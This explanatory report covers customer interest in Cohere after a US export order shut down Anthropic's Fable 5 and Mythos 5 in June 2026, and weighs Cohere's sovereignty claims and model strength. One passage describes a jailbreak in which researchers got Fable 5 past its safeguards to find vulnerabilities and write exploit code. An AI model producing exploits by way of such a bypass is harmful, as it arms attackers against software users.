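# Customer demand for Cohere after Anthropic's June 2026 model shutdown

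## What was shut down in June 2026, and what does Cohere sell?

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes the Claude family of models, which people and businesses use for programming, research and office work. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order (the June order) covering Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The shutdown lasted until 1 July. Within days of its start, Cohere, a much smaller AI company in Toronto, said that businesses, governments and investors were contacting it in large numbers. The value of that interest depends partly on what Anthropic's customers had lost and what Cohere could sell them.

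### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts to "distil" Fable 5, or train a rival model on its answers. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's early count. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity restrictions and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for firms that defend software and infrastructure. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme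 in early June.

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release. Export lawyers call such a letter an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. The letter's central demand, quoted in Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor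 a lawful resident of the United States, and that the term also covers organisations incorporated elsewhere.

Americans lost access to the models even though the order did not bar them. Under the "deemed exports" category of US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as shipping it to that person's home country. Blocking traffic from abroad would therefore not have been enough, because the order also covered people such as an engineer on a work visa in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality that same evening, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that sorting customers was impractical because they all shared one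 cloud service. The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's decision, though it is hard to see what else the company could have done at such short notice.

It is unsettled whether the government had the power to do this. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that, until June, US export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware. Fable 5's customers send prompts and get answers back, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on servers they cannot reach. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the Commerce Department had classed comparable cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that treating a prompt and its reply as a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch. The department's best counter-argument is probably that someone who asks a model enough questions can copy part of its ability without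 seeing the weights, a process called distillation. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later but kept the right to reimpose it.

### Two accounts of the reason

Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter described it differently. A Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick named a danger but did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 created it.

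Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. By the end of June, Anthropic had traced the matter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

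If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already buy elsewhere. However, the results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product during a dispute. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. The two accounts of the reason for the order are also compatible, because a jailbreak is one way a foreign agency might get at the hacking abilities underneath Fable 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers suspected a third motive, which was to further punish Anthropic for refusing, earlier in the year, to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

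### How access came back

The models came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was back for users worldwide on 1 July. The public had been without it for nineteen days.

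According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to several conditions for restoring access: it would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it conceded that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

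On 30 June Anthropic could not say when Fable 5 would return to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which some businesses buy it. It was also still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

### What Anthropic's customers lost

Every other Claude model stayed available throughout the shutdown, including Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest generally available model before 9 June. Companies that had already built software on Opus 4.8 could keep running it unchanged.

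The clearest complaints came from computer security professionals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, where companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs an advisory firm, said the halt cut short the time defenders had to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models. Gloster also said that even a selective ban would have split teams at American companies, because many of their engineers and researchers are not US citizens. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They wrote that it had "taken the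 best models away from defenders".

Bloomberg's report is good evidence of annoyance but weaker evidence of damage. It quoted advisers, a security company's founder and policy experts, and gave no count of stalled projects or lost money. Outside security, most businesses probably lost little, because they had only three days to build on the new model. A few firms had started earlier. The payments company Stripe, which tested Fable 5 before launch, told Anthropic that the model had done in a day a code migration that would have taken a team over two months. Most subscribers had only begun a trial. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra cost until 22 June, and the shutdown took up most of that period.

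The order also alarmed some European lawmakers. Sobhan reported that they called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A foreign buyer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would therefore still have faced the risk of Washington restricting access.

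### Cohere and its products

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. According to the research firm Sacra, Gomez had earlier co-written "Attention Is All You Need", the research paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in modern language models. Cohere sells to businesses and government agencies, not consumers. Many of its customers work in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, where rules or caution limit where data can go. Cohere has an agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, under which it advertises "sovereign AI" with headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Sovereign AI roughly means AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control, though people disagree considerably about how much control the term requires.

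Cohere's main language models are called Command. Like Claude, they answer questions, draft text and run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps. Two other products, Embed and Rerank, help customers search their own documents. North, launched in January 2025, combines these products into a platform where a company's staff can query internal data and build agents. Early testers included Royal Bank of Canada and LG. *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026) reports that a second version, North 2, launched on 5 October 2026 with caps on how much customers' agents can spend. Anyone who contacted Cohere in June was therefore asking about the first version.

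A customer can use a model like Command in two main ways. With API access, the customer's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet from servers that the supplier controls. An API (application programming interface) is the set of rules the two programs use to exchange data. The customer installs no model and usually pays by the amount of text processed. With private deployment, the supplier's model runs on the customer's own servers or in an isolated account at a cloud company, and the data stays there. North can even run "air-gapped", on machines with no connection to outside networks, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI models and platforms*. Cohere also sells API access, and its Model Vault service falls between the two options, with hardware reserved for a single customer.

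Cohere makes most of its money from private deployment, in which customers run its models themselves. In May 2025, the company told Reuters that private deployment made up roughly 85% of its business, with profit margins reaching 80%, and that most revenue came from long-term contracts (Wang, 2025, *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*). Cohere had shifted its focus to these deployments in the third quarter of 2024. The figures come from Cohere itself and predate the shutdown by thirteen months, but they show that the company was already selling private deployments before Washington gave customers a new reason to want them.

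"Inbound" is a first contact from a possible customer, such as an email, a call or a form on the website. Making one takes very little effort and doesn't commit the sender to buying anything. If the sales staff think the enquiry is serious and pursue it, it joins the "pipeline", the possible sales that a company is working on but has not closed. Many of these sales never close, and companies differ in how readily they add an enquiry to the pipeline.

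Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a company's income from signed subscriptions and contracts at one moment, expressed as a yearly rate. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* implies recurring income of about $20 million a month. A fast-growing company can reach that rate in the last month of a year and still have earned far less than $240 million over the year.

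## Who contacted Cohere, and what did they want?

The claim about demand for Cohere started with Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer and a former leader of Meta's AI research lab. She told the television programme *Bloomberg Tech* on Monday 15 June that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds". According to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, these inquiries came from companies, governments and investors. In her published remarks, Pineau doesn't say how many there were or name anyone who made one. Anthropic had received the June order late on Friday afternoon, so the inquiries she described reached Cohere over a weekend and part of Monday.

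Other articles soon repeated the word. Bergen and Nussbaum used it in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, a Bloomberg story of 16 June about the reaction abroad. BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, which introduced a podcast with Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst, also used it. All three articles appear to rest on the same interview, rather than on separate observations of a surge.

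Within a week of the order, Pineau also told *Handelsblatt*, a German business newspaper, that "the phone has been ringing constantly" and "the pipeline is full". osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*, which carried the remarks in English, adds that governments, companies and investors began calling as soon as they heard of the restrictions, looking for new partners. The German version, *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026), opens by reporting a sudden jump in demand for AI suppliers outside the United States. Cohere is the only supplier osna.fm quotes, so the headline's claim of global demand relies on Cohere's own account of the calls it received.

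Cohere's pipeline would have included possible sales from earlier months, and could already have been nearly full on 11 June. So "the pipeline is full" may not be a stronger claim about new demand than "huge number of inbounds", even though it implies that sales staff thought the enquiries worth pursuing.

### Businesses looking for a second supplier

Pineau told Bloomberg that business customers wanted to "diversify the set of technology that they can rely on". They were asking about both the models and what Pineau called the "orchestration and governance platform", software that assigns each step of a task to a model or agent, controls what data agents may use and records what they do. Cohere's product of this kind is North.

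A business can diversify and still use Anthropic. It might keep Claude for most of its work and pay Cohere for a backup, or use each company's models in different departments. Either would be a sale for Cohere, but a much smaller one than a full replacement.

Businesses faced outside pressure to make such calls. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, told chief information officers in *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* that reliance on a single model was "a fatal liability" and that they should pay for backup options at once. It also warned that falling back on an older model from the same supplier would rarely be enough for critical work. Its advice to build systems that can switch models quickly fits the interest in orchestration software that Pineau described. Gartner conceded that all this would be expensive. It also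 sells advice on such problems, so it had some reason to sound urgent.

None of the June reports names a business that contacted Cohere. The businesspeople who spoke publicly raised other concerns. Florian Douetteau, who runs the French AI company Dataiku, came closest to Pineau's account when he told Bergen and Nussbaum that no reasonable enterprise could now rely on a single model based in another country. But he was arguing for investment in European models, and did not say that Dataiku was looking for one.

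Security and technology executives wanted Anthropic's models back. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that their open letter to the administration had more than 170 signatories by 19 June. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government that companies thinking smartly would want as much capability as they could get. The executives may also have looked for a backup in private, but the letter is their only request on record. Many buyers probably also expected a short interruption. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told DW that the market believed Washington would soon lift the curbs, which it did.

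European executives had been fairly relaxed about the risk until then. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of UK organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. Yet 43% said cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run it. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said after the shutdown that this was still true of most executives he spoke to. His account deserves more weight than most here because he talks to many buyers and was not claiming a rush of business for himself. He also said no ready alternative existed. Birchall discusses the French model developer Mistral and the European data project Gaia-X as options for European companies,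 but does not mention Cohere.

### Governments worried about access

Pineau said the "large number of inbounds from governments around the world" came especially from outside the United States and China, because those governments feared for their own access to the technology. That worry is not yet a request for a product, and a government that asks about sovereign AI could want any of several things. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some people use the term for keeping sensitive data inside the country, others for controlling the data a system uses, and others for being able to train new frontier models from scratch. A private deployment of Command could keep data in the country, but it would not enable a government to train its own models.

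Cohere did not identify any of these governments. Canada's is the obvious candidate, since Cohere is Canadian and Canada had just lost access to a model it was using. BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had gained access to Mythos just over a week before the order.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, spoke about the shutdown on 14 June during a visit to Ireland, blaming "over-reliance on certain models" and saying that nobody had done anything wrong so far. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that he thought the mistake would be to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". Hemmadi's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* (2026) adds that he wanted "redundancy" in the AI tools that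 countries use for security and critical systems. This closely matches what Pineau said the callers wanted, which makes her account more believable. But none of Carney's reported remarks mentions buying from Cohere. He had also been calling since early in the year for a coalition of "middle powers" that would share computing resources, so the shutdown strengthened a policy he already held.

European officials were just as worried, and some were angrier. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington viewed Europe "as an enemy". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology sovereignty, on avoiding "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers". But her comment was about an EU programme the Commission launched in early June, before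 the order, so it is better evidence that Europe already wanted alternatives than that it was reacting to the shutdown.

In practice, European leaders mostly tried to regain access to American models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said on 17 June, "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight. The same day, he led talks in Evian with other G7 leaders and technology executives on how "trusted partners" might still deploy the most advanced models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron planned to push for European access to the models and had discussed options with Amodei. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who was also at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access to US models.

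France also announced a purchase, but from a different supplier. Sébastien Lecornu, the prime minister, said on 16 June that the civil service would roll out a tool based on Mistral's models. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, citing the Anthropic shutdown. A roll-out across a civil service takes more than four days to plan, so France had probably chosen Mistral before the order and then used the shutdown as a reason to announce the choice. Lecornu also said that the French company ChapsVision would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that it had renewed its contract there for several years in late 2025, and that the contract was still fully in effect. An old supplier can stay in place for years even after a prime minister announces a switch, and a government's enquiry to Cohere is much weaker evidence of a switch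 than such an announcement.

None of this rules out private calls. Governments often approach suppliers quietly, and a ministry that asked Washington for an exemption could have called Cohere the next day. Public evidence supports Pineau's account of the motive, but there is no public record of the calls.

### Investors asking for advice

BetaKit reports that investors came to Cohere "looking for advice", but Pineau does not say in the published remarks what the advice was about. Anthropic had filed plans for a stock market listing days before the order, and bankers thought it could raise $30 billion to $60 billion, so investors had an obvious reason to ask people in the industry how far a government order could damage an AI company. Investors asking that question would not be customers and might not be considering an investment in Cohere.

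Cohere seems to have hoped these conversations would bring in investment. In the *Handelsblatt* interview, Pineau said she hoped investors would diversify their holdings, which would let Cohere "continue training increasingly larger models". She described investors' interest and appealed for their money in the same interview. As with the businesses and governments, no investor has been named.

### Why "huge" cannot be measured

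Cohere did not disclose how many enquiries it received or how many it gets in a normal week, and nobody can calculate the increase without both figures. Suppose it received 60 enquiries that weekend. That would be six times as many as usual if a normal weekend brings 10, but only a fifth more if it brings 50, and a busy sales team might call either increase huge.

The normal level of inquiries was probably rising already. Before the shutdown, BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* reported Gomez as saying that about 80% of Cohere's revenue came from the United States in 2025 and less than half by early 2026, while the business more than doubled. If total revenue started at $100, the part from outside the United States grew from about $20 to more than $100, at least a fivefold increase. The percentages are Gomez's own and are rounded, but they suggest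 that foreign buyers had been approaching Cohere in growing numbers for months, and that some of those who called in June would have done so without the shutdown.

It is also unclear how many of the callers were already customers, since Pineau spoke of "business customers". The telecoms company Bell signed a partnership with Cohere in July 2025 and was rolling out North to its managers nine weeks later. If a company like Bell called in June 2026 to ask for more, Cohere might earn more, but it would not have gained a customer. An existing customer might also call just to check that its service was safe from a similar order.

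Cohere also didn't say how many callers had used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was open only to invited firms, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most callers were probably worried about losing a tool they depended on, such as Opus 4.8 or a model from OpenAI, rather than replacing one they had already lost. That kind of worry can change how a company buys software for a long time, but it can also fade once the service comes back.

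Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall. If one in a thousand had contacted Cohere, that would be about 300 enquiries, which could well keep Cohere's phones ringing constantly even though Anthropic would hardly notice.

### How far to trust the claim

Pineau was in a position to know, and nobody seems to have contradicted her. Her claim is also quite plausible, given Gartner's advice and the alarm among governments. But she was speaking on television for a company with products to sell, three days after a much larger rival had lost its best ones, and reports of high demand tend to attract more inquiries. She also gave no number for "huge", so nobody could prove the claim wrong.

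Cohere also used the moment to promote itself. Pineau appeared on AI Inside, a technology podcast, to argue for models that businesses run themselves. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, an opinion piece of 17 June, Gomez (2026) presented the alternatives as sovereign AI or "digital serfdom". He attended the G7 lunch that week, then made his case on stage at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, and over dinner with reporters, as described in French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*. At the fair, he told AFP that without home-grown technology a country's ability to defend itself would be "what others allow" (*Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*). This publicity could have prompted calls later in the week as much as the shutdown did. The first weekend's calls are better evidence of the shutdown's effect, since most of the campaign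 had not yet happened. Nolan interviewed Gomez for an article published on 23 June, which still gave no count of callers.

The closest thing to corroboration comes from Augure, another Toronto company, which told BetaKit that emails and inbound requests had increased greatly since Fable 5 went offline. This makes it less likely that Pineau invented the surge, and suggests that people were looking for Canadian AI in general, not only Cohere. But Augure, like Cohere, is selling a product, and it serves a rather different market. Its launch announcement offers lawyers, therapists and defence contractors a chatbot hosted in Montreal, with a free version and paid plans at 20 and 80 Canadian dollars a month. Augure competes on keeping data out of reach of US law and doesn't claim to beat Claude on standard tests. For such a company, a few dozen emails might be a large increase. Augure gave no figures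 either, and the same buyer could easily have written to both companies.

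## Could Cohere replace what Anthropic's customers had lost?

Unlike Anthropic, Cohere could offer the customers who called it a model that would keep running after the supplier cut contact. But its models were weaker than Fable 5, and even than the older Claude models that had stayed online. How useful Cohere was to a customer therefore depended on what that customer used AI for.

### How private deployment limits a cut-off

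A customer with API access never has a copy of the model. Anthropic's servers check the customer's access key before answering each request, so the company can end the service within an hour by setting the servers to refuse requests for Fable 5. A government that wants to end the service only has to write to the supplier, as Lutnick did on 12 June, without finding any of the customers.

In a private deployment, the customer keeps the model's weights and the software that runs them on its own machines. Cohere's strongest model, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. At one byte each, they take up about 218 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the machines have no connection to outside networks, neither Cohere nor a government can shut them down remotely. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere cannot access such systems remotely or revoke the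 service. He was describing his own product, so a buyer should still check that the software contains no licence key that expires. Command A+ carries less of that risk because Cohere published its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download and use them commercially.

The protection is weaker if the customer doesn't own the machines. An isolated account at an American cloud company counts as private deployment, but the US government could order that company to close it. Microsoft's *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026* offers Command A+ as a service "managed by Microsoft", which leaves the buyer about as exposed as a Claude customer. A government could also order any customer that does business in its territory to stop using the model.

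Even a disconnected customer needs things from outside, and another state could still block several of them:

- Updates. The customer would keep the version it had, including any flaws that people later found in it. Models also age quickly. Fable 5 was the top-ranked model in June, and Anthropic's own Opus 5 had narrowly passed it by late July.
- Support. Cohere's engineers could no longer help with repairs or adapt the system to new work.
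- New chips. Servers wear out, and wider use needs more of them. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the EU depends on other countries for both the design and the manufacture of advanced chips.
- Rented computing. Raconteur also reports that customers had booked all the rental capacity on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips through August to September 2026. Prices had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 per chip-hour since October 2025, so a customer that lost its rented servers that summer would have struggled to find others.

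A customer in this position would probably have months or years to find something else. Fable 5's users had no warning at all.

### The argument against depending on one country

Gomez told Nolan that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk" and compared it to building a system with a single point of failure, which computer scientists learn early never to do. In his opinion piece of 17 June, he wrote that a change in one company's policy or a geopolitical shift could instantly cut off access to vital systems. On this view, the risk comes from relying on one supplier, and it matters little whether that supplier is trustworthy or its government friendly.

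Frosst applies the same reasoning to countries. If all of a customer's technology comes from one country that sometimes shuts off access, he told BetaKit, "that's not a foundation you can build on". He recorded the interview before the shutdown, so his argument wasn't a response to it. He doesn't want countries to build everything themselves, though. In *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI*, Romanska (2026) reports that he draws a comparison with Canada's nuclear industry, in which power plants run under domestic oversight but use imported parts.

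Within two weeks of the June order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This supports the argument even though Anthropic may have been a special case because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, and OpenAI had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July, after tests by the Commerce Department.

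OpenAI described its limit on GPT-5.6 as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic had no choice. OpenAI's customers also didn't lose a model they were already using, because GPT-5.6 had not come out. The OpenAI case is therefore good evidence that the US government might delay the newest model from any American company, but weaker evidence that it would switch off older models that businesses have built their work around, which it has not done even to Anthropic.

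Switching to Cohere wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, because a customer that moved all its work there from Anthropic would again have one supplier in one country, and would rely on Ottawa to allow updates. Holding its own copy of the model would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Gomez's advice to governments is also a little at odds with using several suppliers. He told Nolan that democracies must "back champions and not spread our bets", because most countries can't afford every layer of an AI system. The two approaches can be compatible if allied countries each fund a champion and buy from several, but the advice is convenient for a company that hopes to be one of the champions.

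### Cohere's own American ties

Cohere has an office in San Francisco and American investors such as Nvidia and Salesforce, and its models run largely on Nvidia's chips. According to Gomez, most of its 2025 revenue came from the United States.

The chips are probably the most serious of these ties. The US government already restricts where Nvidia may sell its best chips, and Canada has no comparable chipmaker. A wider restriction would make it harder for Cohere to train new models and for its customers to expand.

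Cohere's San Francisco office gives the US government a more direct way to restrict the company. US export law covers technology in the United States, so a model that Cohere's staff trained or stored there could need a licence before it was sent to Toronto or to a customer in Berlin. Cohere could reduce this risk by keeping its model weights in Canada. The risk is small for Command A+ anyway, because US export rules generally exclude software that anyone can already download. It would be larger for a future model that Cohere kept private.

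American investors matter less, at least for continuity of service, because a minority shareholder cannot turn off a customer's server. But they could refuse to fund the next model if Washington disapproved, and their stakes may count against Cohere under ownership rules.

Gomez's opinion piece gives three tests for telling real sovereignty from marketing. The customer should be able to adapt the model and choose when to update it. It should keep its data on infrastructure inside the country, with no remote access for outside companies. And it should be able to move the system elsewhere and keep it running if an outside service closes. Command A+ on a bank's own disconnected servers passes all three, leaving aside the supply of new chips. The same model on Cohere's API fails the data test and probably the continuity test. Cohere's sovereignty claim is therefore fairly strong for its private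 deployments, which made up most of its business in 2025, and weak for the rest.

### How European rules might treat a Canadian company

The European Union may soon apply a different test, based on who owns and controls the supplier. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the June order, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*. According to its explanatory text, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and one danger is that a "unilateral" decision in another country could interrupt a service. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* found that the 129-page document uses "sovereignty" or "sovereign" at least 72 times without defining it.

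The proposal sets out four levels of assurance for cloud services. Level 1 requires a provider to have an establishment in the EU, keep customer data there and meet basic security rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act*. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the other three. Level 2 requires proof of independence from non-EU countries and openness about the software supply chain. Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff, though the Commission can recognise providers from other countries. Level 4 requires full control over the software supply chain, without interference from outside the EU.

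Cohere could probably reach Level 1 through its planned Berlin headquarters. Level 2 is harder to predict, because Canada is outside the EU and a US court might claim authority over Cohere through its San Francisco office. At Level 3, Cohere would fail on ownership. Its shareholders would hold about 90% of the company after the merger with Aleph Alpha (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). Cohere would then need the Commission's recognition. This is plausible, because the Commission promises market access to firms from partner countries that meet the required level, and Canada and Germany signed a technology alliance in early 2026. Recognition would still be a political decision, which Cohere could not secure through its technology alone.

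Cohere appears unable to qualify for Level 4. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* describes a test of whether anyone in a non-EU country has effective control over the design, development or maintenance of a service's components, and Cohere designs and maintains Command in Canada. The Commission expects this level to cover only about 1% of workloads, so Cohere would lose little business.

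The effect on Cohere may be limited. The levels apply to cloud services, and a hospital that runs Command on its own servers may not be buying one. The rules would also affect public-sector buyers first, though Wilson Sonsini expects private companies to use them as a reference (*European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*, 2026). The proposal had not become law by October, but governments can act on foreign ownership without it. Stan reports that in May the Dutch authorities blocked the American company Kyndryl's €100 million purchase of Solvinity, a cloud provider that runs the national digital identity system.

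### How strong Cohere's models are

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines about ten tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into one score, its Intelligence Index. Cohere's Command A+ scored 37 at its launch on 20 May 2026, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models (Artificial Analysis, *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). Fable 5 scored 64.9 on 9 June, nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cohere was also well behind other open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had judged three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, comparable to the leading proprietary models at between half and one-sixth of the price.

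The firm has since made the index harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. On the version in use from mid-June, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Opus 4.8 had never gone offline, so most of Fable 5's users could stay with Anthropic and still use a model fairly close to the one they had lost.

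Free models improved quickly in the same period. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranked third among all the models then available, downloadable or not. In August, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model about an eighth the size of Command A+, scored 52.

Command A+ scores 6 on the current version, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 23, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57 for a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* shows that Command A+ was still Cohere's highest scorer, ahead of its coding model North Mini Code at 3. Command A+'s score fell from 37 to 6 because the tests got harder, but the harder tests are closer to the long, complicated jobs that customers now give to AI agents.

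Command A+'s best result was on a measure of how often a model declines to answer instead of answering incorrectly. In May it ranked first at 86%, about 3 points ahead of the next model, but it answered only 9% of the test's questions correctly. The model is also fast, and VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports mathematics results close to those of much larger models.

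Some critics think none of this is enough. OPM Wire's *Cohere, the Lululemon of frontier LLMs*, a post on a Canadian finance blog, calls Cohere "completely irrelevant" to the race for the best models. Its best argument compares Cohere's flagship with Gemma 4 31B, a free Google model that scored slightly higher. By the blog's estimate, Cohere's model costs two to four times as much to run because of its size and design. A business that wants to keep its data in-house could install Gemma, or a stronger Chinese model, on the same servers. The post is a polemic, and some of its claims, such as which tools Shopify's staff use, are guesses, but the scores support its main complaint.

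Cohere says it has a different goal. BetaKit summarises Frosst's position as not trying to be huge or to build "a digital god". Many business tasks, such as finding a policy, summarising a file or filling in a form, don't need the strongest model, and training a model further on one company's work can matter more than its general ability. OPM Wire accepts this but questions why anyone would start from Cohere's model when Gemma is free.

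There are still some decent reasons to choose Cohere. It sells North and help from its engineers along with the model, and a ministry without AI specialists may need both. Cohere lists 48 languages for Command A+, including all 24 official languages of the EU. Some governments will not use Chinese models for sensitive work, however well they score. But these are reasons to buy Cohere's service more than its model. Washington would find a downloaded copy of Gemma just as hard to switch off as one of Command.

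### A security team and a bank

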